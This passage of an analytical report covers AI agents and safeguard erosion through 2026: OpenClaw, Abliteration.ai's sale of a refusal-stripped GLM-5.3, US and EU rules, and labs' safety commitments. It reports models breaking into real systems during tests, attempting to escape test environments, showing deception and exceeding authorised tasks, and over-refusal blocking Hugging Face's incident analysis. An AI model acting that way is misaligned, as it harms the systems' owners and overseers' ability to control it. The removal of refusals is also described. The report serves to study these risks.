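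Model providers could do more, since they can close a customer's account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. But OpenClaw users who rent a model pay its provider, so providers earn revenue as OpenClaw grows. In August 2026 OpenClaw's new installer could still use an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had blocked OpenClaw. The installer could also use models stored on the user's own computer, which no provider can switch off.

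A regulator would have trouble finding a company to restrict, because the foundation sells nothing and users install the software and choose the settings themselves. The law may have more effect on businesses that use agents. Brooke Johnson, chief legal officer at the software company Ivanti, told Axios that companies will answer for what their agents do just as they answer for their employees.

### OpenClaw in late 2026

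OpenClaw was still growing in the autumn. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, let several people share an agent's work. It had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and contained about half of all the code changes the project had accepted. According to *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation* (Watt, 2026), the software company Red Hat began sponsoring the foundation on 9 September to improve governance and security for business users. The project was still releasing new versions in October.

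OpenClaw has gained safeguards. *OpenClaw 2.0* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that an iPhone app released in June lets users approve actions by voice. Users can now also run work on temporary cloud machines that hold no lasting passwords. But these safeguards are optional, and by default OpenClaw still runs commands without asking.

### Whether the standard fell

The larger companies did not loosen their restrictions to match OpenClaw's defaults. Anthropic kept approvals in Remote Control, Nvidia added a sandbox, and OpenAI moved the agent off the user's computer. There is also little sign that these companies were losing customers to OpenClaw. Few people used agents from any company in early 2026, and OpenClaw's users were often renting the larger companies' models.

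But the incumbents' agents can now do more damage than their earlier ones. An agent that controls a Mac's screen or works through the night has more chances to make a serious mistake than one that waits in a chat window. When an agent works unattended, a person can't approve each step. With dots, OpenAI lets users decide in advance what the agent can do alone and relies on a separate, probably automatic check for the rest. An automatic check may catch things that a tired person would approve without reading, but it removes a human decision that earlier products often required.

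OpenClaw is only partly responsible for that change. It showed that many people wanted an agent that works unattended, and OpenAI hired its creator to lead work on personal agents. But by September, the larger companies were also competing with each other. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents dots as a challenge to a Meta product. OpenAI launched them less than a day after news that it was holding back a newer model over safety concerns, and ran them on an existing model.

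Security became a selling point even among small projects. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy liked the idea of OpenClaw but was wary of running it, and pointed to NanoClaw, a much smaller alternative that isolates everything by default. The startup AI.com advertised a "secure implementation of OpenClaw" around the Super Bowl, before it had a product that people could use.

Security is a selling point for agents because the person who chooses one is usually the person who loses an inbox or a password when it fails. Airbnb's hosts and guests had less reason to want housing rules because the harm fell on tenants. Competition between agents may therefore do much less to protect people who didn't choose the agent. In the Australian gym case, the person using OpenClaw moved up the waiting list at the expense of a member who had not chosen it.

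## Abliteration.ai: selling a Chinese open model with its refusals removed

On 31 August 2026 Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 that answers most of the requests the original refuses. Z.ai, the Chinese company that trained GLM-5.3, had released the weights three days earlier. OpenClaw gave models more freedom to act, but people who connected it to a rented model still got the refusals the provider had trained into the model. Abliteration.ai sells the lack of refusals, and Z.ai can't suspend it.

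### What the company sells

*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company started in 2025 and describes its product as AI that "doesn't say no". Customers send requests over the internet, as they would to a rented model. The company says on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, that software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can switch to its service with very little new code.

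The customers named on the page include red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with permission to find weaknesses, and trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse on websites. The page also names machine-learning researchers, companies that need artificial training data, and defence and government contractors. All of them can have good reasons to want text that ordinary models won't write. For example, a trust and safety team might need thousands of abusive messages to train a filter. But the page is marketing, so it shows who the company wants as customers and not who is paying.

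A spokesperson told Wright that the models still won't write about self-harm or describe child sexual abuse material, and they can't make images or video. Customers set most of the other limits themselves by writing rules for when the service allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates a request. One example on the home page blocks a request for help harassing a colleague. A careful company could use these rules to build a fairly strict product, but an attacker can leave them out.

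Unlike Anthropic with Fable, Abliteration.ai keeps none of its customers' data by default. Customers can send a log of each decision to their own systems, but the company would have little to search if someone reported a crime.

The subscription costs $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026), a short article on a small news site. Business customers may pay a different price. People are unlikely to choose the service to save money, because ordinary GLM-5.3 is already cheap on hosts such as Cloudflare.

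This makes Abliteration.ai a clearer test than most companies of the third step in the feared sequence, in which users switch because a restriction is gone. Cloudflare offers the same underlying model, so customers who choose Abliteration.ai instead probably do so because the refusals are gone. If the company had thousands of paying customers, that would be good evidence that many people will switch to escape refusals.

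There is little public evidence of the company's size. It has competitors, including AllModels, whose *Abliterated Model Router* resells versions of GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model with their refusals removed. AllModels gets the GLM version from several suppliers. These companies evidently expect customers, but their listings don't show how many they have.

### Why Z.ai can't suspend it

OpenAI could cut off the toy maker FoloToy, but Z.ai can't do the same to Abliteration.ai, because Abliteration.ai serves its own altered copy of GLM-5.3. The makers of open-weight models have no idea how people are using them, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

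Z.ai tried to reduce the risk before releasing the weights. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. But anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Abliteration.ai was selling its version within three days of the weights' release.

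A licence can give a model's maker some legal power over companies that use the weights, but GLM-5.3's custom licence places few restrictions on startups. Companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before they use the model commercially, according to noze.it's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*. For smaller companies, the licence works much like the permissive MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

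Other Chinese developers set stricter licence terms. The newsletter Interconnects notes that the licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires a commercial agreement from anyone who runs the model as a service for others. MiniMax M3's licence prohibits some uses outright. Moonshot could refuse to let Abliteration.ai sell an altered Kimi K3, but to enforce that refusal it would have to notice the breach and sue in a foreign court, which is much slower than closing an account.

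### Which gatekeepers remain

The company still depends on other firms, probably most of all on cloud hosts. Even the smallest usable version of GLM-5.3 needs 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), so a startup that sells access to it probably has to rent servers. A host could stop the service by ending the contract, but the startup could then look for another host. The host would also need a reason to give up the revenue, since offering a model that answers questions about hacking isn't a crime.

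Payment firms can also act without waiting for a law. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper reported that the site carried videos of abuse. Losing card payments would hurt a service that charges individuals $20 a month, but it would matter less to one that sells mainly to companies, which can pay by bank transfer.

Model repositories have the least power over a company that is already operating. Hugging Face, the largest repository, hosts Z.ai's download page for GLM-5.3 and could take the files down, but Abliteration.ai needed to download them only once.

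Abliteration.ai would be easier for a regulator to pursue than Chinese e-cigarette makers were for the FDA, because it is an American company with an office in California. However, the regulator would have difficulty finding a law that the company breaks.

### How capable the model is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In an assessment published on 17 September, it found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Other testers broadly agree, though they used different models and methods.

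| Tester | Finding |
|---|---|
| Irregular, an AI security company | GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, its best result for an open model |
| Epoch AI, a research group | GLM-5.3 is where the best closed models were 6–7 months earlier |
| UK AI Security Institute | The earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4–7 months behind, compared with 6–10 months for open models through most of 2025 |
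| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April |

The first finding comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the second from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the third from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the last from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

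GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In figures reproduced by KIberblick, Z.ai reports that the model scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8 for Fable 5. It still trailed the best closed models on tests of turning a flaw into a working attack.

Removing the refusals seems to reduce this ability very little. Anthropic's researchers made their own altered copy of GLM-5.3 and gave both versions three standard tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The original scored about 90% on each. The altered copy scored 3%, 2% and 12% but was about as capable as the original, according to Wright (2026) in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*. Abliteration.ai also says its version reasons and programs as well as the original.

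Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers think open ones are dangerous. CAISI, which doesn't have that interest, reached a similar view of the model's abilities.

### The case against selling it

Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the launch alarming. He objected that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation", and that American technology was helping to run these models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor, predicted that a grey market of similar companies would follow.

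By June, well before this launch, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for attacks, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In late September and early October, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. They used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee.

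On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

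None of these accounts involves Abliteration.ai. Skilled attackers have little need for it, because they can alter a model themselves or use a copy someone else has altered. The company probably makes more difference to people who lack the skill or the hardware, since it saves them the work for about the price of a streaming subscription. If many of its customers are such people, the service adds to the danger even though the weights were already public.

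### The case for it

The company's co-founder says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. A bank testing whether its systems can withstand an AI-assisted attack needs a model that won't refuse to write one.

The best-known example of refusals blocking legitimate work comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an attacker used an autonomous AI agent to break into its systems, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse its logs, which were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, as SiliconANGLE reports in *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle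 attacker* (2026). It ran the model on machines it controlled, which also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data in-house.

This is good evidence that strict safeguards can hurt legitimate users when they most need help. It is weaker evidence that users need Abliteration.ai's product, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact. Hugging Face needed a model with looser safeguards that it could run itself, and an ordinary open-weight model was enough.

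Wright thinks Abliteration.ai is aiming at programmers who are tired of unnecessary refusals, especially since Fable 5 arrived in June with stricter refusals. Anthropic loosens its safeguards for security teams it has vetted, but vetting takes time, and a company under attack may not have applied in advance. Small firms and independent researchers may have trouble qualifying. Abliteration.ai is therefore most useful to people who can't get vetted access or can't wait for it. Some of them are dishonest, and the company will have trouble identifying them because it keeps no data.

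Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argued more broadly for open weights in an open letter in July, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on using Chinese open models in the United States. He wrote that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices. He also argued that open models are easier to make safe, because many more researchers can examine them and find flaws.

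Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the models a ban would remove. The letter came out before Abliteration.ai's GLM product and didn't defend removing refusals. Huang's point about safety applies only partly here, because outside researchers can find a weakness in GLM-5.3 and Z.ai can fix it in the next version, but nobody can make Abliteration.ai install the fix.

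### American policy

In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which the largest American developers can give the government new models for a safety check before release. Wright reports that all open-source models are exempt. The administration hadn't explained what the check involves, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. No federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

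The framework doesn't cover Abliteration.ai, which is not one of the largest developers and builds on an open model. Even if it did, the company could decline to take part. At a White House summit on 29 September, technology executives signed a second agreement, promising to "self-police". Trump reportedly described it as "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce it in court.

The government has been much tougher on a closed provider. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Officials can do this only when a company controls access to its model, because they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption for open models is therefore partly practical,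 but it puts the heavier obligations on the companies that have more safeguards.

Congress has concentrated on where models come from. In April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They asked for documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee's report, published in November, found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. It compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought for similar reasons. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment.

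The report warns that a model can be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and put it in other products. Abliteration.ai has done roughly this with GLM-5.3, which it sells as "Abliterated Large v2", although its home page gives the original name.

Z.ai, which the report calls Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list restricts what American companies can export to Z.ai but doesn't generally stop them from downloading what it publishes. The chairmen want to go further and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. Abliteration.ai would then lose some of the government contractors it hopes to serve, but because its model is Chinese, not because the refusals were removed. The company could keep those customers by altering an American open-weight model instead, and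 the chairmen also want the United States to build better open-weight models.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, divides binding duties between the company that releases a general-purpose model and companies that change it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

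A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document how it made the model, give useful information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. GLM-5.3 may not qualify for this exemption, because its licence requires a review for very large companies and so doesn't meet the usual definition of open source.

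The Act adds duties for companies whose models pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The companies must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if a company releases the weights. If GLM-5.3 is above the threshold, Z.ai arguably has to consider before release that other companies will remove the model's safeguards.

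A company that modifies a model can also take on these duties, but Abliteration.ai probably hasn't done enough to qualify. Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 suggest that a modifier becomes responsible when it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A few thousand dollars of computing is far less than a third of what it takes to train a model of this size. A modifier that does pass the threshold has duties only for the changes it made.

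The threshold spares small companies that make harmless adjustments, such as teaching a model legal vocabulary. But it is based on effort, and removing a model's refusals takes very little effort while greatly changing what the model will do. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could still decide that a low-effort change makes a company responsible.

| Measure | Status | Does it reach Abliteration.ai? |
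|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Introduced August 2026, voluntary | No, open models are exempt |
| House chairmen's proposals | Published November 2026, not law | Only its sales for federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and only if it keeps using Chinese models |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Applied from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Probably not, because its modification is too small |
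| EU duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | Applied from August 2026 | Yes, if it offers a chatbot in the EU, but compliance is easy |
| Criminal law on hacking | Long in force | Mainly its customers, unless it knowingly helps with a crime |

### Rules for companies that host models

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes rules that would come closer. Developers would have to test how well safeguards resist removal before they release a model's weights, because a release may be impossible to undo. Obligations would also extend to companies that host the model for others.

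The second idea would cover Abliteration.ai. The company handles every request its customers send, so it could check who they are, much as New York requires booking websites to check a rental host's registration, and refuse the most dangerous requests. Lawmakers would have to decide which requests such companies must refuse, which is hard because a security researcher and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Checks on customers are easier to write into law, and they would leave the service open to the red teams the company says it wants as customers.

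Such a rule would also apply equally to AllModels and any other American seller, so no seller would lose customers to a domestic rival by complying. It would not reach foreign hosts that ignore American law, or people who run an altered copy on their own machines. Running a copy would still require expensive hardware and some skill, which many customers paying $20 a month probably lack.

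## What the largest developers did to their own safeguards

Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic weakened some of their written promises about when they would hold a model back, but they also tightened the limits on what their strongest models will do for strangers. When they cited competition as a reason for a change, they pointed to other developers, not to startups that build on someone else's model. This doesn't fit the feared sequence in full, in which the companies that train the leading models loosen their safeguards to keep up with products like Abliteration.ai's.

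| Safeguard | Date | Change | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to stop | April 2025 | Loosened: OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system | Rival developers |
| | February 2026 | Loosened: Anthropic narrows its commitment to delay | Rival developers |
| Sexual content | October 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI announces erotica for adults, then shelves it | Staff, advisers and investors, who opposed it |
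| | January 2026 | Tightened: xAI limits Grok's editing of photographs | Governments and public anger |
| Military use | February 2026 | Anthropic keeps two limits, and OpenAI signs a deal | The Pentagon, as a customer |
| Help with weapons and hacking | May 2025 | Tightened: Anthropic adds filters | Its own safety policy |
| | April and June 2026 | Tightened: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, then releases Fable 5 with strict filters | The models' own abilities |
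| Pace of development | Summer 2026 | Tightened: OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Break-ins by their own models |
| | September 2026 | Tightened: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests |
| | November 2026 | Tightened: Anthropic delays training and pauses general releases | Its own standards, and perhaps its critics |

### Promises to stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its process for handling severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that reaches the "High" level of capability must have adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception. OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

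Before using the exception, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected, including Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI. Under the clause, company policy allows the last step of the feared sequence, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. But it would have to announce any use of the clause, and it doesn't appear to have announced any.

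In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The promise didn't depend on what anyone else was doing.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made it depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could double the speed of AI progress:

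- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that its risks are contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

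Suppose Anthropic has trained such a model but hasn't finished its safeguards, and a rival with weak safeguards is two months behind. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to wait. Under version 3.0 neither promise applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead and its rival isn't careful. This is when competition puts the most pressure on safeguards. It may also be the usual situation, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

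The new policy is only partly a retreat. Anthropic still says it will maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It also promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review for the most capable models. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

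The reason Anthropic gives in its policy is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

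This is better evidence for the last step than anything in the earlier cases, because an incumbent relaxed a restriction and said competitors were the reason. But the middle of the sequence is missing, because Anthropic changed the policy in anticipation and didn't say it had lost users to a less careful company. The competitors it had in mind also train their own models. A startup that rents Claude, or sells an altered GLM-5.3, can't overtake Anthropic in developing more capable models.

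Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed slow government action and tests that couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they would help someone build a weapon. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

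Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said another reason was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could force a costly slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But his account suggests that a strict promise can make a company less honest in its testing, which is an argument for a weaker promise that the company will keep.

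Anthropic could drop its promise without breaking the law. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher writes that Anthropic supported the law but complied by publishing a separate, less detailed document that sets out levels of risk without binding safeguards. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. A violation of the law would carry a fine of at most $1 million.

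### Rules that bent before a launch

A company can also keep its policy and interpret it generously. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes three examples:

- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in August 2025 that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a programming model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
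- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity capability as High. The framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods.
- Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model that same month. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance, but it pointed to those for the older model. It later said it had done additional ones.

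The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, and each company disputes that it broke its own rules. The cases do show that the company releasing a model also decides what its own safety rules mean. They are weaker evidence about competition, because a company may want to release a model quickly even when no rival is close.

### Erotica on ChatGPT and edited photographs on Grok

Restrictions on sexual content are the safeguard most like those in the earlier consumer cases, because a user can easily switch to a chatbot that allows more. xAI's chatbot, Grok, already had a "Spicy" mode and looser rules when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who verified their age. Altman said he wanted to "treat adult users like adults". When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI wasn't the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez,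 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

OpenAI twice delayed the launch of sexually explicit chats in ChatGPT, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The objectors worried that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot and that children would see the material. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of such chats and of emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot attributes the decision to OpenAI's focus on other products. OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora, that same week.

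The original plan may have been partly a response to Grok, although Altman's stated reason was adults' freedom. If so, an incumbent came close to copying a less restricted rival before people inside and around the company stopped it. Some of its investors wanted to keep the restriction, contrary to the feared sequence's assumption that commercial pressure favours fewer restrictions.

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X, the social network where Grok was posting the images. Officials in California and the European Union also opened investigations.

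xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but left the ability in place. Within days, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for paying users as well. Regulators could act quickly because one company ran both the chatbot and the website, and it wanted to stay in those countries.

### The Pentagon changes supplier

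In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Claude became the first leading AI model authorised for the government's classified networks. According to Fudan University, Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The department wouldn't accept those limits. In February 2026 it stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but its statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, allowed the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight procedures. Critics said this could allow a broad range of military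 uses, including surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon clearly left Anthropic because of a restriction, which is rare in the earlier cases, and price played no obvious part. Anthropic kept the restriction, but it no longer limited the customer it was written for. Another of the largest developers supplied the replacement, so the Pentagon didn't need a startup or an open-weight model to get what it wanted. The Pentagon is also an unusual customer, because it could punish a supplier that refused as well as take its business elsewhere.

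Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. Some people evidently downloaded it because they liked that the company had refused the government, or because they had just heard of it. The downloads show that the same restriction can drive away one customer and attract others. But we can't tell from a few days of downloads whether these users stayed, or whether their subscriptions made up for the lost contract.

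### Stricter limits on the strongest models

Developers have most clearly tightened safeguards against help with weapons and hacking. In May 2025, Anthropic followed its own policy and switched on stronger protections, including automatic filters that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons in users' requests and the model's answers. It says the cost was reasonable. Bengio and colleagues found that other developers also released models with extra safeguards that year, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

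In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. The company said the model was a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real improvement in exploiting software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic waited until 9 June to offer the general public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with cybersecurity and biology filters.

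Fable 5's refusals annoyed some programmers, and in August Abliteration.ai began selling an unrestricted model to people like them. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether a startup can make a large developer loosen its safeguards. Anthropic reworked its biology filter to block fewer harmless requests. But it kept strong cybersecurity and biology filters on Fable 5.2 in November, and later that month it paused general releases because its filters weren't good enough. Abliteration.ai may be too small to matter to Anthropic, so this case is weak evidence about the effect a large competitor of the same kind would have.

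The strength of developers' safeguards also still varies widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way around the safeguards of four leading models. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI says the developers with weaker safeguards could close the gap with defences their competitors already use.

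If competition had pushed all four developers down to the same low standard, the costs should have been much closer together. But one round of tests can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The gap also limits how much a strict developer can achieve alone, because an attacker can try another model if one refuses.

### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests. Several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, probably in the July break-in that led Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2 for its defence. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model went on believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

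According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes and stops the model if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a tool that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment.

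More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". His objection applies to most of the tightening in 2026, which was voluntary and which companies could reverse.

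In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it was holding back when it launched its dots agents. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed OpenAI by only weeks. Customers would have had reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model.

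### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new leading models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

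The February policy probably didn't require any of this, since Anthropic had close competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a race. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up about half the lead. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

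The effect of the training delay may be smaller than it sounds. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs, which nobody outside the company can easily check.

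Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay may not explain the rise, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. But a restriction is easier to keep when it doesn't drive investors away, and the feared erosion of safeguards starts with restrictions that hurt the company keeping them.

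Anthropic was also under pressure from people who wanted more caution. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. Amodei didn't say that this pressure had influenced the decision.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable ones, which gives a rough idea of how far it will go alone. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he proposes. Competition probably explains much of the difference, although Amodei also describes the 14 days as a first step.

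### Whether all the labs give in

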